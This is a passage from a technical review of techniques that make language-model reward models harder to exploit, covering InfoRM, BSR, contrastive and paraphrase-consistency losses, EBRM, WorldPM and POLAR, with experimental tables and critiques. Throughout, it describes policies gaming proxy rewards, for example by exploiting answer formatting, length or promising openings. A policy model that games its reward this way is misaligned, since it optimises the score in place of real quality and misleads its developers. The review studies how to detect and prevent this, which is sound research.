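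The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM-trained policy and how often it preferred the policy trained with a KL penalty against an ordinary reward model. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Base model | Helpfulness prompts: InfoRM | Harmlessness prompts: InfoRM | Harmlessness prompts: InfoRM with IBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 to 9.9 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 to 9.1 | 37.6 to 32.9 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
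| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 to 14.7 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 33.9 to 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 to 12.1 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 42.1 to 18.8 |

InfoRM wins easily on helpfulness prompts, but on harmlessness prompts it loses slightly more often than it wins with two of the four base models. In those two cases, a plain KL penalty on an ordinary reward model protected the policy about as well. Accuracy again predicted the result poorly for Llama3, since InfoRM had raised its accuracy on harmlessness comparisons from 70.3% to 72.8%, the largest gain on familiar data among the four models.

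Adding IBL shifted the results in InfoRM's favor for all four models. It also worked better than adding a KL penalty to InfoRM, by a wide margin on helpfulness prompts and a small one on harmlessness prompts. But IBL changes what the policy is trained to maximize, so its success shows that the representation is useful for controlling the optimizer, but not that the compressed reward model is robust by itself.

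The later paper also introduces the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of the policy's responses that are outliers. A response counts as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses would be expected to lie as far out, assuming those followed a normal distribution. In a comparison on one model and dataset, Miao and colleagues found that only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the overoptimized responses from the others. This casts some doubt on the older CSI, which uses Euclidean distance, although the CSI measures distances from clusters and not from single responses.

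MOP stayed low throughout training with InfoRM, both with and without IBL. The low MOP with IBL was nearly guaranteed, because IBL directly penalizes the distance that MOP measures, so it is much weaker evidence against overoptimization than the low MOP with InfoRM alone. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence that IBL helps.

### BSR and uneven hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, locate the problem in the length of the hidden-state vector, called its norm. With a linear reward head w and hidden state h, the score is

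r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between the two vectors. The researchers found that ‖w‖ stays close to 1 during training. To increase the gap between a chosen and a rejected response, the network therefore has to move their hidden states apart or align the difference between them more closely with w. During ordinary training, the distance between the two hidden states grew, and it grew far more for some pairs than for others.

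Hong and colleagues hypothesize that uneven norms are a major cause of overoptimization. If two hidden states point in the same direction and cos ψ is 0.1, the one with a norm of 50 scores 5 and the one with a norm of 100 scores 10. A response whose hidden state has a very large norm could therefore get an extreme score without having more of whatever the direction represents.

To control this, they add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

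L = L_BT + λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)²

Most of the experiments used λ = 0.001. With this penalty, the measured hidden-state norms varied much less and stayed in a similar range on familiar and unfamiliar data.

It isn't obvious from the formula why this happens. A batch with scores of 50, −50, 1 and −1 gets no penalty because the scores average zero, while a batch in which every response scores 1 is penalized. Differentiating the penalty gives a gradient proportional to the batch average, which is the same for every response, so BSR pushes all the scores in a batch up or down together. Hong and colleagues say that the penalty targets outliers, and they print a different gradient, proportional to each response's own score.

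The penalty may still slightly discourage large differences in average score between prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss does little to prevent these differences. When they are large, the batch average varies more with the prompts in the batch, which increases the penalty. This effect is weak, and the experiments don't establish whether it explains the change in norms.

Other loss functions gave mixed support to the hypothesis. A loss that pushes scores further apart than usual made ranking worse, as Hong and colleagues had predicted. A hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between scores once it reaches a set size, sometimes helped. But a loss that divides the gap by the size of the two scores did worst, even though it removes most of the incentive for large norms. Hong and colleagues conclude that norms carry useful information and need only gentle control.

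### Accuracy or gold reward?

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Hong and colleagues define overoptimization without reference to a policy. They call a reward model overoptimized when its accuracy rises on familiar comparisons but stalls or falls on unfamiliar ones. Lambert would call this overfitting, and a reward model could avoid it while still giving a few bad responses the highest scores.

Their main experiment measures this kind of generalization. They trained reward models on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, labeled by ArmoRM as the gold model, and tested them in four ways. The in-domain test used the training prompts and other responses from the same 17 language models. The other three tests used new prompts, responses from four new language models, or both. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the ordinary reward model and BSR each ranked correctly. For the last three tests, the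 percentages are converted from rank correlations.

| Base model | In-domain | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 80.8 → 81.0 | 75.6 → 76.2 | 75.3 → 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 78.0 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | 79.4 → 80.5 |

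The gains are consistent but small, at most about one percentage point, and are larger for the 3-billion-parameter models. Accuracy fell much more on responses from new models than on new prompts. This matters for optimization because a policy's style changes as it trains.

Only one experiment tracked the gold reward during optimization. Hong and colleagues used RLOO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each of the two 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. With the ordinary reward model, the proxy score kept rising but the gold reward stalled in the second half of training. With BSR, both rose throughout. The stall may be the start of overoptimization, but the gold reward didn't fall, so the experiment can't show that BSR prevents or delays a fall.

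A third set of experiments had no gold reward and used 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on Skywork preference data. These produced the main results, a gain of over 5% on difficult comparisons and a 7% higher win rate with 40% shorter responses.

The difficult comparisons are the hard subset of RM-Bench. In the easy subset, the better response also has the more impressive style.

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
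|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| BSR, λ = 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

As λ increases, accuracy rises on the hard subset and falls on the easy one, and the overall score hardly changes. The reward model seems to rely less on style without getting better at judging content. That could still help under optimization, because a policy can easily exploit style. Hong and colleagues cite a finding by RM-Bench's developers that accuracy on the hard subset was the best predictor of policy quality, while accuracy on the easy subset hardly predicted it at all.

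They then trained a policy against the version with λ = 0.001 and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts win rates for response length. Its win rate was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The 7% gain is a relative increase, equal to 0.6 percentage points.

The fall in length is much larger, from an average of 2,180 with the ordinary reward model to 1,337 with BSR. But the starting policy averaged 2,247, so training against the ordinary reward model hadn't made responses longer, and BSR had no growth in length to prevent. BSR is still useful here because it produced a more concise policy of about the same measured quality.

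Hong and colleagues also compared the effective rank of the hidden states, a measure of how many directions they use. For the ordinary reward model, it was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench. For BSR, it was about 33.5 on both. BSR thus spreads the training data over more directions than ordinary training does, while InfoRM is designed to compress its representation. If both methods make reward models more robust, it is probably not just because less information reaches the score.

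### Does BSR just slow the policy down?

There is some reason to think that BSR doesn't delay overoptimization just by weakening the training signal, even though it is supposed to rein in extreme scores. Raising the chosen response's score by 5 and lowering the rejected one's by 5 leaves the batch average unchanged, so BSR doesn't directly penalize the gaps that teach the policy which response is better. Hong and colleagues also sampled two responses per prompt in RLOO, which compares each response's score with the other's, so any amount that BSR adds to or subtracts from both scores cancels out.

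An indirect effect is still possible. If hidden-state norms become more even, the reward gaps between a policy's own responses may shrink. Both RLOO runs used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, and Hong and colleagues don't mention putting the two reward models on a common scale, so smaller gaps would act like a stronger KL penalty.

The results suggest that the BSR-trained policy changed appreciably during training. In the AlpacaEval experiment, its average response length fell by 40%, while the other policy's hardly changed. In the gold-reward experiment, the BSR-trained policy ended up better aligned with ArmoRM. Slower training alone wouldn't explain this better alignment if the gold reward under the ordinary reward model had already reached its maximum.

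Hong and colleagues plotted the proxy score against KL but tracked the gold reward over training, so their results don't show whether BSR gives a better policy at the same KL. A best-of-n test could check this, and with enough samples it could also show whether the gold reward ever falls under the ordinary reward model.

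## Do contrastive and paraphrase-consistency objectives help once a policy is trained?

InfoRM and BSR restrict a reward model's hidden states without specifying which responses should have similar representations. Contrastive learning specifies this by training a network to represent related inputs similarly and unrelated inputs differently. Paraphrase-consistency training applies a similar constraint to scores, penalizing a reward model when it scores two wordings of the same answer differently.

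Reward models trained with contrastive or paraphrase-consistency objectives have produced somewhat better policies than ordinary reward models. But most of the experiments measured the policy only at the end of training or at a single n in best-of-n sampling, so they can't show whether overoptimization was delayed. One contrastive method did delay the fall in gold reward under PPO, but it didn't change the reward model's representation.

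### Contrasting whole responses

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, noticed that an ordinary reward model often gives chosen and rejected responses very similar representations. To separate them, they tried SimCSE, a contrastive method for sentence representations. SimCSE passes each text through the network twice. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, makes the two representations slightly different. The loss for text i is

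−log [ exp(sim(h_i, h′_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h_i, h′_j)/τ) ]

Here h_i and h′_i are the two representations of text i, and the sum runs over every text in the batch. Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose τ is 0.1, the batch has four texts, and one text's two representations have a similarity of 0.9. The loss is 1.04 if its similarity to each of the other texts is 0.85, and 0.05 if that similarity is 0.5.

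SimCSE doesn't use the preference labels, so it pushes two good answers apart as readily as it does a good answer and a bad one. It may give the reward head more distinctions to work with, but it doesn't emphasize the distinctions people care about.

The researchers added this loss to the Bradley–Terry loss and ran PPO with no KL penalty. The proxy reward was steadier than with an ordinary reward model, and the resulting policies did slightly better in evaluations of helpfulness and harmlessness. The steadier proxy reward is only weak evidence of robustness because there was no gold reward to compare it with.

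### Contrasting where a response is heading

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) used the preference labels to decide what to contrast. They borrowed the idea from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how likely each action is to lead to a chosen goal. For a language model, the action is writing the next token, and the goal might be a correct solution.

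For each preference pair, they take hidden states from the reward model's last layer at randomly chosen tokens. A positive pair consists of two tokens from the preferred response, with the later one serving as the goal. A negative pair consists of a token from the preferred response and a goal token from the rejected one. Training raises the cosine similarity of the positive pair, f⁺, and lowers that of the negative pair, f⁻:

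L_C = −log σ(f⁺) − log(1 − σ(f⁻))

L = L_R + λL_C

L_R is the Bradley–Terry loss and λ is 0.5. The paper omits the minus signs from L_C, which would reverse its effect in the joint loss. If f⁺ is 0.8 and f⁻ is 0.6, L_C is 1.41. Lowering f⁻ to −0.5 reduces L_C to 0.85.

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the score at the end of a response, while L_C also trains the hidden states in the middle. These depend only on the text so far, so the network has to represent where that text is heading. This seems to work. Given only the beginning of a mathematical solution, a reward model trained with L_C was usually better than an ordinary one at predicting whether the solution would be correct.

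It may also create a loophole. Nath and colleagues point out that an unfinished response can score highly if it is likely to reach the goal, so a policy might learn to write promising beginnings.

### Large gains in scoring, smaller gains for the policy

Nath and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 258,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same math problem. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The contrastive loss raised AUROC by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks that supplied the training problems, and by an average of 0.04 on five others. In a separate experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the contrastive loss raised accuracy on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless comparisons from 68.2% to 70.5%.

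They then used PPO to train a policy against each mathematical reward model, with the same settings. The table shows the percentage of problems each policy solved, averaged over four runs.

| Test | Starting policy | Ordinary reward model | Contrastive reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
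| ASDiv | 77.7 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The contrastive reward model produced the better policy on every test, by an average of 1.7 percentage points when tests are weighted by size. Nath and colleagues suggest the gain was modest because the reward model's training data was off-policy. A different model, Mixtral-8x7B, had written the solutions, so the reward model was not trained on the policy's own mistakes.

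The choice of measure may also explain part of the gap. Nath and colleagues scored one solution per test problem, so their AUROC compares solutions to different problems. A reward model can get a high AUROC by giving low scores to every solution of a hard problem, but this doesn't help a policy choose between two solutions to the same problem.

There is some evidence that the new representation helps in choosing among sampled solutions. Nath and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each problem and compared the hidden state at every token with the average final state of the preferred training solutions. They discarded any solution whose similarity fell below zero at any token. A majority vote among the remaining solutions was right on 59.6% of MATH problems, compared with 55.6% for a vote among all 50.

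With the ordinary reward model, the policy ended below its starting accuracy on four of the seven tests, while with the contrastive one it didn't fall on any. The largest drop was 1.9 points, on MAWPS. Delayed overoptimization could produce this pattern, and accuracy is an unusually trustworthy measure of quality here because the answers can be checked. But final accuracy doesn't show where accuracy peaked. Under the ordinary reward model, accuracy on MAWPS may have risen and then fallen, or it may have fallen from the start, in which case there was no peak to delay. Testing saved checkpoints and plotting their accuracy against KL would settle this without human labels or a gold model.

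### Same meaning, different score

A policy can raise its score without improving its answers if the reward model's scores depend on wording. Suppose 64 versions of an answer are equally good, but their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Choosing the highest-scoring version raises the score by about 1.2 on average, even though the answer is no better.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested how much ten of RewardBench's leading reward models react to such changes. They altered the benchmark's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, including paraphrases, typing errors and changes of format.

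In RewardBench's math problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The test included two GRM models, which are trained to keep generating text. Paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of GRM-Llama3.2-3B from 90% to 76%, and replacing some letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets reduced that of GRM-Llama3-8B from 90% to 51%, about chance. This training evidently doesn't keep a reward model accurate when the wording changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reproduces the benchmark, also describes large drops in accuracy after minor edits.

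Some of these weaknesses matter more than others for overoptimization. A policy controls only its responses, so it can't exploit a reward model's trouble with misspelled or encoded prompts, but it can easily learn to put its answers in boxes.

### Tying the scores of paraphrases together

To reduce this sensitivity, Wu and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with numerical quality ratings. They trained a reward model to minimize

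(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the rating of response y and ỹ is its paraphrase. If the original gets 3.0 and the paraphrase 2.5, the second term adds 2.5 to the loss. This term constrains the scores, not the hidden states. With a linear reward head, two paraphrases can still have quite different representations, provided that the difference doesn't affect the score.

The table compares this reward model with an ordinary one trained on the same ratings. Each cell gives the ordinary reward model's result first.

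| RewardBench category | Original accuracy | Accuracy after changes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, which contains subtle comparisons, the new loss roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs rather than higher accuracy on the altered ones. On Safety, the new loss lowered accuracy on both.

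The benefit also extended well beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the average drop caused by the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop caused by paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4. Automatic paraphrasing may sometimes erase the small differences that make one response in a Chat Hard pair better, in which case no reward model could recover the original ranking.

Wu and colleagues tested the new reward model with best-of-64 and with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the responses that best-of-64 selects. They didn't use PPO. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the new reward model beat the ordinary one in every setting, winning up to 59% of comparisons. Among response pairs of nearly equal length, it won 58% and 57% of the best-of-64 comparisons but only 52% of the RAFT comparisons. Each of these figures comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, so the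 52% result is consistent with no difference.

Best-of-64 has a KL of only 3.2 by the usual formula, so the test shows better selection at one point on the curve, under mild pressure. If the reward model's sensitivity to wording is mostly noise unrelated to quality, reducing it should raise α in the formula of Gao and colleagues. But as in the earlier worked example, a test under such mild pressure can't distinguish a larger α from a smaller β.

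### Better policies with little or no gain in accuracy

Consistency across paraphrases is not enough to make a reward model useful, since a model that gave every response the same score would also be consistent. Its scores also have to change when a small change in wording alters the meaning. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, tested this with pairs of similar prompts that need different answers, such as questions about the primary colors in additive and subtractive color models. Given a prompt and both answers, people picked the right answer 83% of the time. Ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward models picked it 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

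Fine-tuning the reward models on examples of this kind raised that figure to 64%, but their accuracy on ordinary comparisons rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. The researchers then trained one policy against an ordinary reward model and another against a fine-tuned one, using questions from Stack Exchange. Human raters scored the policy trained against the fine-tuned model 57.8% for usefulness and the other 50.9%. Relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed. Held-out accuracy alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer the fine-tuned reward model.

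Adversarial training, which trains a reward model on inputs designed to fool it, can improve the policy while making the reward model look worse. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out data than the ordinary one. Yet a language model judge preferred the policies trained against the adversarially trained model, and adversarial training tended to keep policies closer to their starting point in KL per token. Better quality at a lower KL is encouraging, but a weaker training signal could produce the same result if the policy trained against the ordinary reward model had already started to decline in quality.

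Accuracy and consistency also do not always occur together in vision-language reward models, which evaluate attempts at a task from images and a written instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes some models that were accurate on average but whose evaluations changed when the instruction was reworded, and others that were consistent but systematically wrong.

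### A contrastive method with a gold reward

Six arXiv searches, two limited to papers from 2025 onward, turned up no curve of gold reward against KL for a reward model with a contrastive loss on its representations. The searches did not cover the wider web. POLAR is a different kind of method because it uses a contrastive task for pretraining. The closest experiment, in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025), contrasted scores instead of representations.

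Lochab and Zhang's method, EBRM, leaves a trained reward model unchanged and adds a small network that estimates how well a score fits a response's representation. This network learns to distinguish the reward model's own score, with a little noise added, from 768 random alternatives. They leave the roughly 25% of pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly out of the training data. To score a new response, EBRM starts from the original score and adjusts it in up to 50 steps toward the value that fits best. If the original score is above 2 or below −2, EBRM starts from a random value between those limits instead.

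The correction can be large. In one example, the original reward model gave 10.59 to a speech arguing that one gender is superior and 7.10 to a polite refusal to write it. EBRM changed these scores to 0.49 and 6.46, which reversed the ranking.

Lochab and Zhang trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 PPO steps against a 44-million-parameter reward model, with and without EBRM, and measured the gold reward with a 7-billion-parameter model. Under every KL penalty they tried, the gold reward peaked higher and began to fall later with EBRM, though the advantage narrowed under the strongest penalty. EBRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench only from 55.1% to 56.2%.

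The higher peak suggests that EBRM did more than slow the policy down. But the researchers plotted gold reward against training steps, so we don't know how far the peak moved in KL.

It is also unclear how much the contrastive loss contributed. The original reward model computes its score directly from the representation, so a network that learned the training scores perfectly would return the same scores. Any improvement has to come from imperfect copying, from the omitted pairs or from the way EBRM handles extreme scores. In a separate comparison, leaving out the misranked pairs raised the gold reward when the KL penalty was low. The limits of −2 and 2 may matter too, because the original scores had a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31. If they were normally distributed, about 40% would fall outside those limits even before optimization. Capping the original scores at the same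 limits would be a useful control. If that delayed the fall as much as EBRM did, the contrastive training would be unnecessary.

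## Does more or different pretraining make a reward model harder to exploit?

The auxiliary losses and bottlenecks described so far apply while a reward model learns from comparisons. Pretraining comes before that and can shape the representation with far more text than anyone could label. Two large projects from 2025, WorldPM and POLAR, added a pretraining stage for judging responses, and both produced reward models that trained better policies. Neither plotted gold reward against KL, so they don't show whether the peak in gold reward moved. A smaller project, GRAM, did plot this curve, with encouraging results over a short range.

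### A stronger base model or an extra stage?

Developers can start from a better language model, one that is larger or has read more text. Or they can keep the same language model and add a training stage before it sees any human comparisons. (Ensembles that vary the pretraining seed have another purpose, which is to get reward models that make different mistakes.)

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) freezes a pretrained model that reads both images and text, and trains only a linear reward head, which has 2,048 weights in the 2-billion-parameter version. The training uses no human preferences, only captions and images paired with altered copies. At 32 billion parameters, this was enough to match or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks. But benchmark rank didn't predict which reward models would do best in best-of-n, where they choose among a policy's responses. The only supervision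 that improved those choices came from the policy's own candidate responses, labelled by automatic checks.

### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added a training stage that uses forum votes in place of annotators' judgments. Researchers at Anthropic had proposed this in 2021, but could test it with only about 5,000 human comparisons. The WorldPM team paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs. The stage uses the Bradley–Terry loss, as ordinary reward model training does, but with cheaper data and at a much larger scale.

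The effect of more pairs depended on the test. On "adversarial" tests, which contain deliberately deceptive responses such as a fluent answer with a factual error inserted, the loss fell as a power law for models of every size. On six "objective" tests, where answers are right or wrong, the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve. The 7-billion model improved a little on some and got worse on harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all six. On "subjective" tests, which record the preferences of people or of GPT-4, the loss soon stopped falling or rose.

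Style explains some of the trouble with the subjective tests. Early in training, the model ranked 82% of held-out forum pairs correctly when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the second figure without lowering the first. The model's preference for length weakened, though it stayed stronger than the voters'. The weaker preference should help under optimization, but it can lower the model's score on a test whose judges like long answers.

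The adversarial tests are still held-out comparisons, so they don't directly measure resistance to exploitation. They use deceptive responses that were written in advance and not tried against this particular reward model. A reward model that catches 90% of the planted flaws may still reward the other 10%, and a policy can learn to produce those.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on three sets of preference data. In their main results, they adjust each reward model's scores for length and formatting, but a policy is trained on unadjusted scores, so the table uses the unadjusted accuracies. Each cell gives the result without WorldPM, then the result with it. OffsetBias and RM-Bench Chat are two of the adversarial tests. The last column gives the score on Arena-Hard, where the reward model picks the best of 64 responses and a language model grades it.

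| Reward model size | Preference pairs for fine-tuning | OffsetBias | RM-Bench Chat | Arena-Hard, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7,000 | 63.8 → 82.4 | 51.9 → 65.1 | 65.9 → 70.3 |
| 7B | 100,000 | 73.0 → 78.2 | 57.4 → 66.7 | 67.9 → 72.1 |
| 7B | 800,000 | 73.5 → 80.5 | 57.0 → 66.7 | 72.4 → 74.6 |
| 72B | 7,000 | 76.3 → 85.8 | 77.5 → 76.0 | 88.5 → 89.7 |
| 72B | 100,000 | 84.5 → 85.9 | 70.9 → 70.5 | 89.2 → 90.4 |
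| 72B | 800,000 | 83.2 → 81.9 | 77.1 → 75.6 | 90.4 → 90.8 |

The extra WorldPM stage clearly helps the smaller reward model. With 7,000 preference pairs, it makes the 7-billion-parameter model more accurate on OffsetBias than a 72-billion-parameter model without it. On RM-Bench Chat, using the larger base model improves accuracy more than adding the stage does. With 800,000 pairs, WorldPM slightly lowers the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on both tests. On Arena-Hard, the gains from WorldPM are smallest with the most preference data, as one would expect if it acted partly like extra comparisons.

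Fine-tuning may also undo some of the benefit. WorldPM scored around 90% on both adversarial tests before fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupts the features responsible for those scores. GRM's text-generation loss addresses a similar problem, so the two methods are worth testing together.

They also describe a "moment of epiphany" in the 72-billion-parameter run. After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss dropped suddenly while the gradients spiked, which they interpret as the discovery of a more general representation of preferences. The evidence for this is thin, and reward models fine-tuned from a checkpoint at 5 million pairs already showed substantial gains before the drop.

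The evidence from optimization is limited, because best-of-64 applies only mild pressure. Another experiment used reward models with different amounts of pretraining to select from 256 responses, a KL of 4.5. With the 72-billion-parameter model, results on AlpacaEval peaked after pretraining on 0.6 million pairs, while those on Arena-Hard improved until about 10 million. These peaks come from varying the amount of pretraining, not the optimization pressure.

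The one reinforcement learning experiment used GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response's score with the average for the same prompt. The policy trained against a WorldPM-based reward model scored 64.5 on an in-house coding test, compared with 56.6 for a policy trained without WorldPM. It also scored about 5 points higher on instruction following and creative writing, but only 0.1 higher on AlpacaEval. The comparison includes only one final score per test and omits the starting policy's scores, so it can't show whether either policy's performance had peaked and started to fall.

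### Pretraining a reward model to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrained a reward model to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model. This stage of their method, POLAR, uses no preference data.

For each training example, they take the beginning of a text and pick two language models at random from a pool of 184, which includes 78 checkpoints from a single training run. One model writes two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and the other writes one, b. The reward model reads the prompt p with two continuations at a time and learns to give the matching pair the higher score:

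−log σ(r(p, a₁, a₂) − r(p, a₁, b))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with "came from the same model" in place of "preferred by a person". No one has to label the data, so Dou and colleagues could train a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model on about 0.94 trillion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter one on 3.6 trillion.

Their justification rearranges the formula for π*, the best policy under a KL penalty, which GRM's derivation also uses. With π_init for the starting policy and β for the strength of the penalty, it becomes

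r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_init(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so specifying a reward is equivalent to specifying how much likelier each response is under the target policy than under the starting one. A network that can tell policies apart should be a good basis for estimating this ratio.

The equation doesn't make telling policies apart the same as judging quality, though. In pretraining, two wrong answers from the same weak model should match better than a wrong answer and a right one. A network could also recognize many models by their formatting. POLAR learns which differences matter to people in a second stage, using 150,000 prompts with three responses each, which human annotators rank. The best response serves as the reference, and the loss teaches the reward model to score the middle one above the worst:

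−log σ(r(p, best, middle) − r(p, best, worst))

During reinforcement learning, POLAR again needs a reference for every prompt. Dou and colleagues collected 1.25 million references from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. POLAR scores each of the policy's responses by comparing it with the reference, and the policy receives that score as its reward.

One example in the POLAR paper asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The reference answer is "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." POLAR gives an exact copy 0.69, a reworded correct answer −1.34, a correct answer that spells out the word first −6.48, and the reference sentence with "2" instead of "3" −9.52. It ranks the wrong answer last, but it also penalizes a correct answer heavily for taking a different form.

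POLAR scores a response by comparing it with a reference, which could make it harder to exploit for a reason unrelated to its representation. An ordinary reward model may give its highest score to a strange response that nobody anticipated. With POLAR, a response close to a good reference should score near the top, so training moves the policy toward a response known to be good.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

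Dou and colleagues used PPO to train four policies against POLAR and several existing reward models, including a version of WorldPM-72B fine-tuned on 100,000 comparisons. The table shows each policy's average score on 20 benchmarks.

| Policy | Before PPO | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
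| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

Both POLAR models did better than the much larger WorldPM-72B with all four policies. The two POLAR models had similar accuracy on preference tests (74.0% and 76.3%), yet POLAR-7B raised Llama's average by 3.6 points more than POLAR-1.8B did. Dou and colleagues conclude that preference tests miss much of what makes a reward model useful. But POLAR-7B's advantage was only about 0.6 points for two of the other policies, and more than half of its advantage for Llama came from five chat benchmarks that language models grade.

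The ablations, which removed the pretraining stage and then the reference as well, give a stronger example of the mismatch. The policy is InternLM3-8B, which started at 56.5.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, ordinary | 63.3 | 57.6 |
| 1.8B, with reference | 72.6 | 59.5 |
| 1.8B, with reference and pretraining (POLAR) | 74.0 | 62.6 |
| 7B, ordinary | 70.8 | 59.7 |
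| 7B, with reference | 76.5 | 60.8 |
| 7B, with reference and pretraining (POLAR) | 76.3 | 63.2 |

At 7 billion parameters, adding the reference raised accuracy by 5.7 points but the policy's average by only 1.0. Adding the pretraining stage raised the policy's average by 2.4 but left accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the pretraining did little.

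Pretraining might make POLAR more robust by exposing it to text from so many models, including partly trained ones, that a changing policy's responses are more familiar to it. Or it might spread out the scores of a policy's responses, which would make the policy learn faster, as in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. Final scores can't distinguish these explanations, but plotting quality against KL could.

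Some individual benchmarks suggest that POLAR is harder to exploit. When Dou and colleagues trained Llama against InternLM2-Reward-20B, an ordinary reward model, Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to 51.7. But its score on HumanEval, which checks whether code works, fell from 71.3 to 59.2, and its MATH-500 score fell from 51.8 to 45.8. With POLAR-7B, AlpacaEval rose to 72.3, HumanEval hardly changed at 70.7, and MATH-500 rose to 56.0. The results with InternLM2-Reward-20B are what overoptimization might look like, because a judge preferred Llama's answers more often while Llama got worse at tasks with checkable results. But we can't tell from the final scores whether coding ability rose before it fell.

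### How much of the gain is due to pretraining?

The reference gives POLAR information that the other reward models lack. Dou and colleagues tried adding the references to the other models' prompts, but this made the resulting policies worse, probably because those models hadn't been trained to use them. In the ablations, which are a fairer comparison, pretraining accounts for about half of the policy's total improvement with the 1.8-billion-parameter model and a little over a third with the 7-billion-parameter model. The rest comes from the reference and from ordinary reward model training.

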